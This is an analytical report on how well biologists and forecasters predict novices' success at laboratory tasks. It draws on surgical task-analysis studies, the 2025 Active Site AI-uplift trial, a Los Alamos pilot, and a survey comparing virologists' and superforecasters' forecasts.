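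How the researchers made their lists also affects the scores. Sullivan and colleagues built the colonoscopy list from interviews with the same three surgeons they then scored, so a surgeon could lose marks for a step that only a colleague considered essential. The list also includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might leave out of a description because every trainee knows to do them. The published scores are totals that don't separate omissions of obvious steps from omissions that would have stopped a beginner.

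Later writers have nonetheless overgeneralized the 70% figure. Clark and colleagues reported it for decisions, but Morozova and colleagues cite them as finding that experts omit almost 70% of the information novices need. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* presents it as a general fact that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies. The figure can't be assumed to hold for laboratory biology, where the tasks and written instructions are different.

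### Biologists in the classroom and at the bench

Education researchers have applied cognitive task analysis to biology. Feldon, Timmerman and colleagues (2010), in *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction*, studied how teaching based on it affected the quality of undergraduates' laboratory reports and whether students stayed in the biological sciences. A US project described on the grants database Grantome used the same method in core laboratory courses in genetics, molecular biology and cell biology. The researchers' premise was that professors leave out many of the steps in solving a scientific problem, often without realizing it, and that this is partly why students give up the subject.

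This work is closer to the case of experts who advise on AI, but it concerns scientific problem-solving more than manual skill. A student can write an excellent report on a failed experiment, so better reports would not show that more students could make a technique work.

In *The Sociology of a Genetic Engineering Technique* (1992), sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch studied a routine method that molecular biologists use to prepare DNA. Practitioners did it in different ways and kept to small details whose purpose they could not explain, some of which resembled rituals. In *Going Monoclonal* (1988), sociologists Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating described similar uncertainty among researchers who made antibody-producing cells. These researchers talked about the work as partly art or magic, and they relied on know-how that written methods did not supply.

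An interviewer can help a surgeon recall a reason she once knew, but can't elicit from a biologist a reason she never knew. A biologist who doesn't know why a detail matters could underestimate or overestimate how hard the task is for novices. She may not realize that beginners will fail if they skip an essential detail, or she may think they need years to pick up a habit they could do without. Jordan and Lynch, and Cambrosio and Keating, described how practitioners worked, so their accounts don't report how often beginners failed because they lacked such details.

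### Whether missing steps make estimates wrong

Leaving out steps could lead an expert to overestimate how many novices will complete a task. Suppose a task has 46 steps, like the list for the airway operation, and novices get each one right 98% of the time. About 39% of them would complete the whole task. An expert who thought of only 20 steps, and applied the same 98% rate to each, would expect 67% to succeed. If prompting brought her to 31 steps, she would expect 53%.

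Experts may not estimate this way. A biologist who has watched many students fail at a technique can say that most people need several attempts, even if she cannot list everything they get wrong. Conversely, Hinds's experts underestimated how long novices would take, even though they reportedly divided the task into as many steps as beginners did.

When interviewers ask directly, experts readily name things that novices find hard. Morozova and colleagues compiled a table of demanding parts of a liver transplant and the reasons each is difficult. The surgeons mentioned that less experienced colleagues misjudge how long an operation is taking, hesitate to ask for help and concentrate on the part they are learning at the expense of the whole. In *Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Understand*, a study of the treatment of children with abdominal injuries, Ahluwalia, Toy and Kennedy report that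 experts agreed on several "novice traps", including poor team coordination. Agreement among experts is weak evidence that novices fall into these traps, since experts can share a mistake, as the trainee algebra teachers did. But it shows that people whose skills are largely automatic can still think about beginners' difficulties.

Beginners can also make up for what an expert leaves out. A video may show a hand movement that nobody described, and participants in laboratory trials could search for such videos online. Written instructions, a second expert's account or a failed first attempt may reveal other missing steps. An expert's omissions matter more when she is the beginner's only source, or when she grades a written plan and unknowingly fills its gaps from her own knowledge.

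Campbell and colleagues tested whether teaching the missing steps helps learners. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to learn the airway operation from either the usual course or a new one based on the interviews. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice on a model. Surgeons who did not know which course each learner had taken then scored them on a 19-point checklist. Learners averaged 17.75 points after the new course and 15.14 after the usual one. The groups did not differ significantly on a knowledge test.

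The usual course therefore brought learners to about 80% of the available points. Yet experts whom Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed teaching this operation at the same university left out more than half of the full list. The two results come from different lessons, and the usual course had detailed slides and feedback during practice, which a novice working alone would lack. Even so, learners evidently learn many steps that an expert might forget to mention. The new course's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because its students practised with an aid that the researchers drew from the checklist used to score them.

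Other trials also suggest that the recovered steps help, at least for people with some training. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, attribute more of the benefit to more specific content than to how designers present it. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. When they pooled four of the trials, surgical trainees taught this way scored about two standard deviations higher on technical performance than those taught conventionally, a very large effect.

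The two studies that compared technical performance among medical students alone found no significant difference. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners may need some basic surgical skill before they can use the finer points. Two small studies are weak evidence for this, and one did not report its method of task analysis. If the explanation is right, though, missing steps are not the main obstacle for complete beginners. An expert who forgot those steps might then misjudge the difficulty for graduate students more than for complete beginners, and an AI system that supplied them all might also help graduate students more.

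To find out whether omissions distort estimates, researchers would need to have the same experts describe a task and predict how well novices will do it. They could choose a harmless laboratory technique, record 30 biologists describing it, and ask each of them what share of novices would succeed. They would then interview other biologists to compile a full list of steps. After reading the list, the 30 would revise their overall estimates and predict the success rate at each step. Finally, novices would attempt the technique with internet access. Some would start partway through, using good material from the earlier stages, so that the later steps got a fair test even if most people failed early.

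If the biologists overestimate novices because they leave out steps, those who left out the most should overestimate novices the most, and reading the full list should lower their estimates and make them more accurate. Among steps that novices find equally hard, the biologists should be most overoptimistic about the ones they forgot. The researchers could also give half of the novices an expert's own description and the other half the full list, to measure how much the missing steps hinder a beginner who can search for them online.

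Such a study would need far more experts than the three that each surgical team filmed. Interviews on that scale are possible. Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists about their decisions after simulated emergencies (*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*), although keeping the interviews consistent across a large team was a challenge.

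## Trials of what beginners can do in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 76 novices with internet access but no AI spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks in a laboratory near Boston. Forty-two of them kept human cells alive to the required standard, 14 assembled DNA correctly, 9 produced a harmless virus, and 5 completed all three tasks. Another 77 novices had both internet access and the leading AI models of the time, and 4 of them completed all three. These are the largest published counts for checking experts' estimates of what beginners can do.

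The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial because nobody knew whether AI's success on written tests would carry over to laboratory work. According to METR, OpenAI's model o3 had done better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice might still be unable to use the model's advice in a laboratory.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults through local universities, social media and community events. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields and a third from other sciences or engineering, but few had much laboratory experience. The typical score on a 30-point survey of that experience was 3 or 4. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial.

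The trial randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. Everyone first took a four-hour lesson in using AI. Both groups could then attend 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week. The internet group could use search engines, watch videos and read forums without posting, but software blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The AI group had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Neither group was allowed to study the tasks between sessions. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group admitted using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

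Staff told the participants what to produce and left them to work out how, with no written methods and no training except in safety. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The first task, a warm-up, was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Two coordinators passed the finished samples to assessors who did not know which group had produced them.

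Hong and colleagues changed three of the standards. On the second day, they added a lower bar for moving on to other tasks because so few people had passed the warm-up. Before anyone had submitted a sample for the DNA task, they cut the amount of DNA required to a fifth to suit the capacity of the laboratory's kits. After the trial, but before learning which group anyone had been in, they also cut the amount of virus required to a fifth, because they had supplied only small volumes of DNA and the new figure matched what their own staff could achieve. Success rates depend on such standards, so a biologist who is asked how many novices could "produce a virus" without being told how much virus counts has to guess the required amount as well as the novices' ability.

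### What the novices achieved

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The AI group came closest to a clear lead in keeping cells alive. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference. Half of the AI group had passed by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for the internet group.

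Most people who failed with the cells failed early. In the internet group, 42 of the 49 people who got their cells through the first of three rounds went on to finish. The warm-up took more attempts than its simplicity might suggest, with a median of eight in the internet group and five in the AI group. The first two days produced mostly failures, but nearly four in five people eventually passed.

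Success rates for the later tasks depend on who was eligible and how much time they had left, as well as on difficulty. Participants had to pass the cell task before attempting the virus task, so 34 people in the internet group could not try it. Of the 42 who could, 9 succeeded (21%), compared with 14 of 53 in the AI group (26%). The AI group's success rate on the virus task was 1.5 times the internet group's among all participants but only 1.2 times among those allowed to try, so part of its lead came from passing the cell task more often. Many participants also became eligible with little time left. The RNA task opened only at the 23rd session, which probably helps explain why so few completed it.

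To learn more from so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. The model uses each task's results to help estimate the others and accounts for differences in ability between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The estimate for finishing all three core tasks was 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI group finished them, because the model also uses that group's better results in the separate tasks.

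Hong and colleagues also broke the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to meeting its final standard. At every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, gives 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22.) They estimated the probability that AI users got further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

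Twenty-one steps are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the four before it. If AI did nothing but encourage more people to start, the AI group would probably also stay ahead at the later steps. More of the AI group did start the tasks, and its members requested materials for the DNA task sooner.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Between the second and the eighth week, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

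### Why more people finished than multiplication predicts

An expert who has estimated each task separately may multiply her estimates to find the share of novices who will complete all of them. In this trial, that method would have given the wrong answer even if every estimate had been exactly right. For the internet group,

0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 = 0.012

or 1.2%, which is about one person in 76. Five people finished. For the AI group the same calculation gives 2.0%, or between one and two people, and four finished.

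Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that people who succeed at one task are no more likely than anyone else to succeed at the next. The rule about the virus task broke this assumption, because all nine people who produced virus must already have passed the cell task. The share who produced virus, 11.8%, is therefore also the share who passed both tasks, and multiplying by 0.553 counts the cell task twice. Without that factor, the calculation is 0.184 × 0.118, which gives 2.2%, or fewer than two people.

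The rest of the gap comes from differences between people. Five of the nine people who produced virus also assembled the DNA (56%), compared with nine of the other 67 (13%). If success at the two tasks were unrelated, an overlap of five or more would occur about 1% of the time. The overlap was smaller in the AI group, where four of the 14 who produced virus also assembled the DNA, compared with eight of the other 63.

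Some participants were evidently better at laboratory work in general, or more persistent. Those who passed one task quickly also had more time for the others. Poor attendance explains little, because multiplying the success rates for the DNA and virus tasks among the 64 people in the internet group who came to at least 35 sessions predicts two finishers, but all five finishers were among those 64.

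Hong and colleagues found that participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of success with the cells. Earlier laboratory experience made no measurable difference, though no participant had much of it.

Differences in novices' chances of success can strongly affect how many complete more than one task. Suppose 15% of novices succeed at each of two tasks. If everyone has the same 15% chance at each task, 2.25% will complete both. If instead a fifth of the novices have a 60% chance at each task and the rest have a 3.75% chance, the average for each task is still 15%, but 7.3% will complete both.

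Experts can therefore underestimate how many novices will finish a series even when they judge every task correctly. To avoid this, they need to estimate each task's success rate among the people who succeeded at the earlier tasks. In the internet group, 55% passed the cell task, 21% of those produced virus, and 56% of those also assembled the DNA. Multiplying these three rates gives the 6.6% who finished. Hong and colleagues partly allowed for this when planning the trial by assuming that people who did well with cells would tend to do well at producing virus. This assumption raised their planned completion rate for the internet group from 13% to 18.8%.

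The correction can be hard to make. A specialist in one technique may know how often beginners fail at it but not whether those who succeed also do well at another technique. Averaging the answers of several specialists would not supply this information. Someone who has taught a full laboratory course is more likely to have it, because she has watched the same students attempt many tasks.

### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

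Only 12 people in the AI group assembled the DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the lab work, so they could fail because of a bad plan or poor technique. Hong and colleagues originally judged that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. On that count, 44 people had the right materials and still failed, which made inexperience at the bench look like the main obstacle.

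*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a different count, which researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND made from the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

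| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 worked from a plan that could not have succeeded, and 17 failed despite having a workable plan. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a success rate at the bench of 21% (12 of 56).

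The 41% is an upper estimate of how well this group's novices could have done the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general, as the overlap between the other tasks suggests. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that would be about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group. In the internet group, 18% succeeded.

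The AI models contributed to the bad plans. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also reported that they frequently proposed the wrong materials. It is less clear that the models left novices worse off. The internet group faced the same choices without the models, and 14 of its 76 members succeeded. Researchers would need to compare notebooks from both groups in the same way to find out.

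Some commentators had taken the trial's result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak to help. For the DNA task, the new count supports the second view more than the first, because nearly half of those who failed had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were. A success rate can also mislead an expert who relies on it. A biologist told that 16% of novices with AI assembled the DNA might conclude that most of them failed because of the manual work, and predict that better advice would change little.

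AI advice has since improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse, so a new trial could find more uplift. But AI planning is still unreliable on harder problems. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete plans for assembling DNA, passed 27% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues made their DNA task simpler than most real ones, so a model could be right about that task and still fail at many others.

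Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Because models are improving, the AI group's results will go out of date faster than the internet group's. The 2025 trial can still be used to check experts' estimates of the baseline rate, but there is no comparable trial for checking their estimates of what novices could do with today's AI.

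### Smaller trials

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study of ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Over three days, participants had to get harmless bacteria to take in a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1. The laboratory states that OpenAI provided the models and insights into how they worked.

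| Result | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

With groups this small, the AI group would lead by at least as much on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance alone. After the second attempt the groups differed by one person. Nearly everyone passed the first day, and most of the failures came on the second.

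The researchers warn that the internet group's three successes out of five are also a poor measure of the baseline rate, because experts helped people who were stuck. They think a good test of uplift should use a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, and their own task turned out to be too easy. In their view, finding a suitable task would take an immense investment in testing candidates on volunteers. If biologists could reliably judge difficulty for novices, much of that testing would be unnecessary.

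In an early version of the pilot, volunteers used an AI system that could see and hear, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would probably have missed this problem. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours in a laboratory. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, although users found its answers long and slow to read. An experienced biologist would know at once that the button did not exist, and so might not expect the instruction to stop a beginner.

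The UK's AI Security Institute has also run internal studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model, but that conclusion includes neither a baseline rate nor a measure of uplift. Transformer also reports a nearly fivefold improvement, but this was in writing feasible laboratory plans, not in carrying them out. Hong and colleagues place the institute's work among the earlier hands-on studies that were very small, short or both.

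The Los Alamos and Active Site trials tested novices under different conditions, so their results should not be averaged into a single success rate. At Los Alamos, participants received a standard set of materials, had help when they got stuck, and worked on one three-day task. Participants in the Active Site trial had to choose materials from a misleading list and divide their time among several tasks, without advice from staff. An expert could correctly expect most novices to succeed under the Los Alamos conditions and few to succeed under the Active Site conditions.

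### How far the rates apply to other novices

Active Site's participants were mostly science students, and those who took the reasoning test scored about 115, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Participants with higher scores did better with the cells, so average people would probably have done worse. If the relationship between score and success in the internet group also holds for average people, about 39% of them would have succeeded instead of 55%. This estimate is rough, but the difference is large, and it matters when an expert pictures a novice as an ordinary adult.

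The trial also spared participants a good deal of work. They had a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to find premises, buy equipment or obtain materials. Staff supplied ready-made DNA for the virus task, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt it. In a real project, each stage uses the product of the one before, so an early failure would hold up everything after it. The virus was harmless and, according to Active Site, simpler to build than some viruses that cause disease, so success with it doesn't establish that the same person could produce a dangerous one.

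The students attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, probably partly because they had pay and a timetable. People without either might quit sooner, though someone with a strong motive might persist longer than any paid student.

Other conditions made the tasks harder than they might be elsewhere. Participants could not ask a knowledgeable friend, post a question online, take a course or read about the tasks in the evening. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory for all five tasks. People in the internet group were still passing the cell task in the seventh week, so more would presumably have passed with more time. The result is a fair test of an estimate for eight weeks of solitary work, but it is weak evidence of what the same people could do in a year.

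The small number of successes also limits the comparison. With 5 finishers out of 76, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline rate runs from about 3% to 14%, so we cannot tell whether an expert who estimated 4% was more accurate than one who estimated 12%. The estimate of uplift is just as imprecise. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

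The separate tasks test the experts better. The interval for keeping cells alive without AI runs from 44% to 66%, which is narrow enough to show when an estimate is badly wrong. The same people attempted tasks with very different success rates, so the trial can also test whether experts know which tasks novices find hardest. For that comparison, the experts must be told that some tasks opened late and that one required success at another.

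## Expert forecasts compared with the trial's results

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, 17 virologists predicted what percentage of its novices would complete all three core tasks. Their median forecasts were 30% for novices with only the internet and 40% for novices who also had AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively. Thirty superforecasters, who were not chosen for their knowledge of biology, made much more accurate forecasts.

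### What the forecasters predicted

In August 2025, the month the trial ended, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Active Site wanted predictions on record before the results came out. Otherwise, biologists who learned that 5 of 76 novices had succeeded might have felt they had expected it all along. METR calls predictions registered in advance a very useful reference point for interpreting a trial.

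Parry and colleagues ran the survey for the institute and also questioned 30 biosecurity experts.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Virologists and biosecurity experts together had medians of 20% and 40%.

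Some of these misses are too small for the trial to detect. It had so few successes that the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 3% to 14% for the internet group and from about 2% to 13% for the AI group. The superforecasters' 8% and the whole sample's 12% are compatible with the internet group's result, but the virologists' 30% is not. For the AI group, every median in the table is too high.

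Combining sound estimates for the individual tasks badly cannot fully explain the virologists' error. A forecast that 30% of novices would complete all three tasks implies that at least 30% would complete each one, but without AI, only 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced virus.

### Baseline error and uplift error

A forecaster can overestimate how well the AI group will do because she overestimates novices in general or because she overestimates how much AI helps them. Subtracting the error in her internet-only forecast from the error in her AI forecast gives the error in her estimate of what AI adds.

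| Percentage points too high | AI group | Part due to the baseline | Part due to the effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 34.8 | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| Superforecasters | 11.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| All forecasters | 21.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 |

About two-thirds of the virologists' error came from misjudging the baseline. The superforecasters had the baseline nearly right, and most of their error came from expecting AI to help more than it did.

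The virologists were the furthest off about novices' success, but when uplift is expressed as a ratio, their forecast was the closest to the trial's modelled estimates. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, compared with about 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole sample. In the trial, the raw ratio was 0.79, because one fewer person finished in the AI group. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence and 1.42 for a typical task.

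This is weak evidence, though, because the trial measured the ratio so imprecisely. The 95% interval for the raw ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the model's interval for the core sequence runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Both contain all three of the forecast ratios. The trial is more informative in percentage points. Its interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, and the forecasters expected gains of 8 to 15. But a forecaster who starts from a high baseline will predict a large gain in points even if she expects AI to do little. An increase of one third adds 10 points to a baseline of 30%, but only about 2 points to a baseline of 6.6%.

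Ratios of medians are also rough because the median forecaster for one group may not be the median forecaster for the other. Suppose one expert forecasts that AI would raise the success rate from 5% to 20%, a second forecasts a rise from 30% to 90%, and a third forecasts 40% with or without AI. Their medians are 30% without AI and 40% with it, the same as the virologists', which implies a ratio of 1.3. Yet two of the three expect AI to at least triple the success rate. To learn how much uplift virologists expected, a researcher would have to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median.

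### What the curse-of-knowledge formula implies

The formula that Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber devised gives a rough idea of how far the virologists' own ability might have pulled their forecasts, if their own success rate serves as the informed value. Nobody measured that rate, so assume it is 95%. The weight *w* on their own ability is then

*w* = (30 − 6.6) ÷ (95 − 6.6) = 0.26

On this reading, the virologists went about a quarter of the way from the novices' true success rate to their own.

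The value of *w* depends on the assumption that virologists would succeed 95% of the time, which may be too high. Active Site lowered its standard for the virus task partly to match what its own staff could achieve, so even trained people might not have passed everything in eight weeks under the trial's rules. If the virologists' success rate were only 60%, *w* would rise to 0.44.

This error doesn't fully explain the virologists' forecast for the AI group. With the same weight, a *w* of 0.26, the AI group's true rate of 5.2% would produce a forecast of 29%, but the virologists forecast 40%. The most obvious explanation for the other 11 points is that the virologists believed AI would help.

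That belief may have been stronger than their ratio of 1.3 suggests, because mixing in one's own success rate raises both forecasts and pushes their ratio towards 1. A virologist with a *w* of 0.26 who forecasts 30% without AI and 40% with it is answering as if they believed AI triples novices' success rate, from 6.6% to 20%. The virologists may therefore have seemed to judge uplift well because they misjudged the baseline.

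None of this is evidence that the curse of knowledge caused the error, because the formula gives a value of *w* for almost any overestimate, whatever its cause.

### What the trial's designers expected

Hong and colleagues had to make their own predictions to decide how many people to recruit. They drew on pilot tests and consultations with experts.

| Success rate | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With AI, planned | With AI, actual |
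|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

They were too optimistic about the sequence as a whole, and more so than the median forecaster in the survey. Their planned rates imply a ratio of 2.1, close to the ratio for the whole sample.

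Some errors in the forecasts are visible only when the tasks are considered separately. The designers expected DNA assembly to be the easiest of the three tasks, but it was much harder than keeping cells alive. Their forecast for DNA assembly was off by 40 points for participants without AI and by 70 points for those with it. The rule that participants had to pass the cell task before trying the virus task may partly explain the error on the virus task, but even among those allowed to try, the success rate was far lower than the designers expected.

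The experts also misjudged where AI would help. They expected it to add 27 points to the DNA task, where a novice must first work out a plan from sequences on a screen, and only 5 points to the cell task, which relies more on manual skill and visual judgment. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on the DNA task and 14 points better on the cell task. The experts probably misjudged the AI models as much as the novices, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use.

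The designers' first surprise came in the warm-up task, where they misjudged how long novices would take more than whether they would succeed. On the second day, they added a looser standard that let people move on if their measurements came within 10%, instead of the original 5%. Anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 could move on anyway. Half of the internet group met the original 5% standard by about the third day, and half of the AI group by about the second. Hinds's experts made the same kind of mistake when they underestimated how long novices would take to learn voicemail functions.

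For cell culture, by contrast, Hong and colleagues write that novices without AI succeeded much more often than anticipated. They say this challenges the assumption that the work is hard for beginners because people traditionally learn skills such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy from a mentor. However, their own planning figure of 53% was almost exactly right, so they must be comparing the result with a broader expectation that they don't quantify. The only sizeable underestimate in their recorded figures is for the AI group, where they planned for 58% and 69% succeeded, and the planned rate is still just within the trial's margin of error.

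Experts erred in both directions within one study, but the evidence that they overestimated is stronger. The overestimates are large and on record, while the evidence for an underestimate is either a difference small enough to be chance or a recollection of what people used to think.

The trial is too small to settle which forecasters were right about uplift, largely because its designers, like the virologists, expected more novices to succeed. With 75 people in each group, it would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference they planned for. At the true baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

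### How firm the ranking of the groups is

The headline finding that virologists did worst and superforecasters did best is based on small groups. Parry and colleagues tested the differences with t-tests, which give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 30% v 10%, p = 0.179 | 40% v 20%, p = 0.065 |
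| Superforecasters against all experts | 8.2% v 20%, p = 0.727 | 16.2% v 40%, p = 0.239 |

None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value of 0.727 may be so high, despite medians of 8.2% and 20%, because a t-test compares averages. A few superforecasters with very high forecasts could bring the averages together while leaving the medians far apart. A rank-based test would have suited such data better.

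Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the respondents to see how often a result recurs. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts for both groups of the trial, biosecurity experts came next and virologists had the highest. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems a strong word when up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order.

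Individual scores provide a third, more persuasive piece of evidence. Parry and colleagues scored every respondent on the 12 survey questions that the trial could settle, rewarding forecasts that were both accurate and precise. The 15 best scores belonged to 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologist among the top 15 would be about 1.5%, and the chance of finding 10 or more superforecasters would be similar. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and a striking pattern picked out afterwards should be discounted a little, but a real difference between the groups is still likely.

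However, all 12 questions came from a single trial in which most people failed. A forecaster who habitually gives low estimates would have done well without knowing anything about novices. If the task had been as easy as the one in the Los Alamos pilot, the same habit might have made the superforecasters the least accurate group.

### Other reasons the virologists might have been wrong

Besides knowing less about virology, superforecasters differ from virologists in having years of practice at turning vague impressions into percentages and finding out whether they were right. People without that practice may avoid numbers near zero, which would almost always lead them to overestimate when the true rate is 6.6%.

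Forecasts for an easy task could help distinguish this explanation from the curse of knowledge. If forecasters drift towards the middle of the scale, they should underestimate success at a task that most novices pass, such as the warm-up, where 78% of the internet group succeeded. Forecasters who project their own ability onto novices should overestimate success, as they would on harder tasks, although the high success rate leaves less room to do so.

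Research on other experiments also suggests that knowing a field does little to help people forecast its results. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly did better. In earlier work, DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group predicted experimental results more accurately than non-experts but were no better at ranking treatments by effectiveness. The best non-experts, whom they identified partly from their accuracy on other forecasts, beat the experts.

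The survey included no educated people from other fields, such as historians or engineers, who also lacked forecasting practice. Comparing their forecasts with the virologists' would show whether knowing virology made the forecasts worse or only failed to improve them. If it made no difference, the two groups should do about equally well.

The virologists may instead have pictured a different trial. Most beginners they have watched had a written method, the right materials and a supervisor nearby, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out the method and materials for themselves. A forecast of 30% might be reasonable for students in an ordinary teaching laboratory. Even a virologist who read that the trial gave "minimal instructions" might not have imagined what a person does on the first morning without any. This explanation overlaps with the curse of knowledge, because an expert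 who already knows which materials to choose will find it hard to see the choice as an obstacle.

Changes to the rules are a less likely explanation for the forecasts' error. Active Site's late reduction in the amount of virus required can only have raised the number of successes, so the forecasts would have been at least as far off under the original standard.

These explanations concern the baseline. Experts may have overestimated uplift for a simpler reason, which is that people who forecast experiments usually expect the treatment to work better than it does. DellaVigna and Vivalt found this on average across their projects, and Hong and colleagues cite them when discussing their own low completion rates. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same bias among specialists in human behaviour, whose forecasts were no better than simple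 rules of thumb and often worse. *Follow the science?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which researchers and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. They were too optimistic about the treatment even after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and self-declared experts in the area were especially slow to accept bad news.

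This habit fits the survey pattern fairly well, since superforecasters overestimated the effect of AI even though they had no bench skills to project onto others. The habit cannot explain why virologists forecast 30% for the internet group, because that group received no treatment.

DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that average forecasts, though too high, predicted quite well which treatments would have larger effects. That is, the forecasts had poor calibration but decent resolution. If the same is true of biologists, their forecasts could still be useful for choosing which tasks to test. The designers' mistake about the DNA task is a reason to doubt this, but it comes from only one ranking of three tasks.

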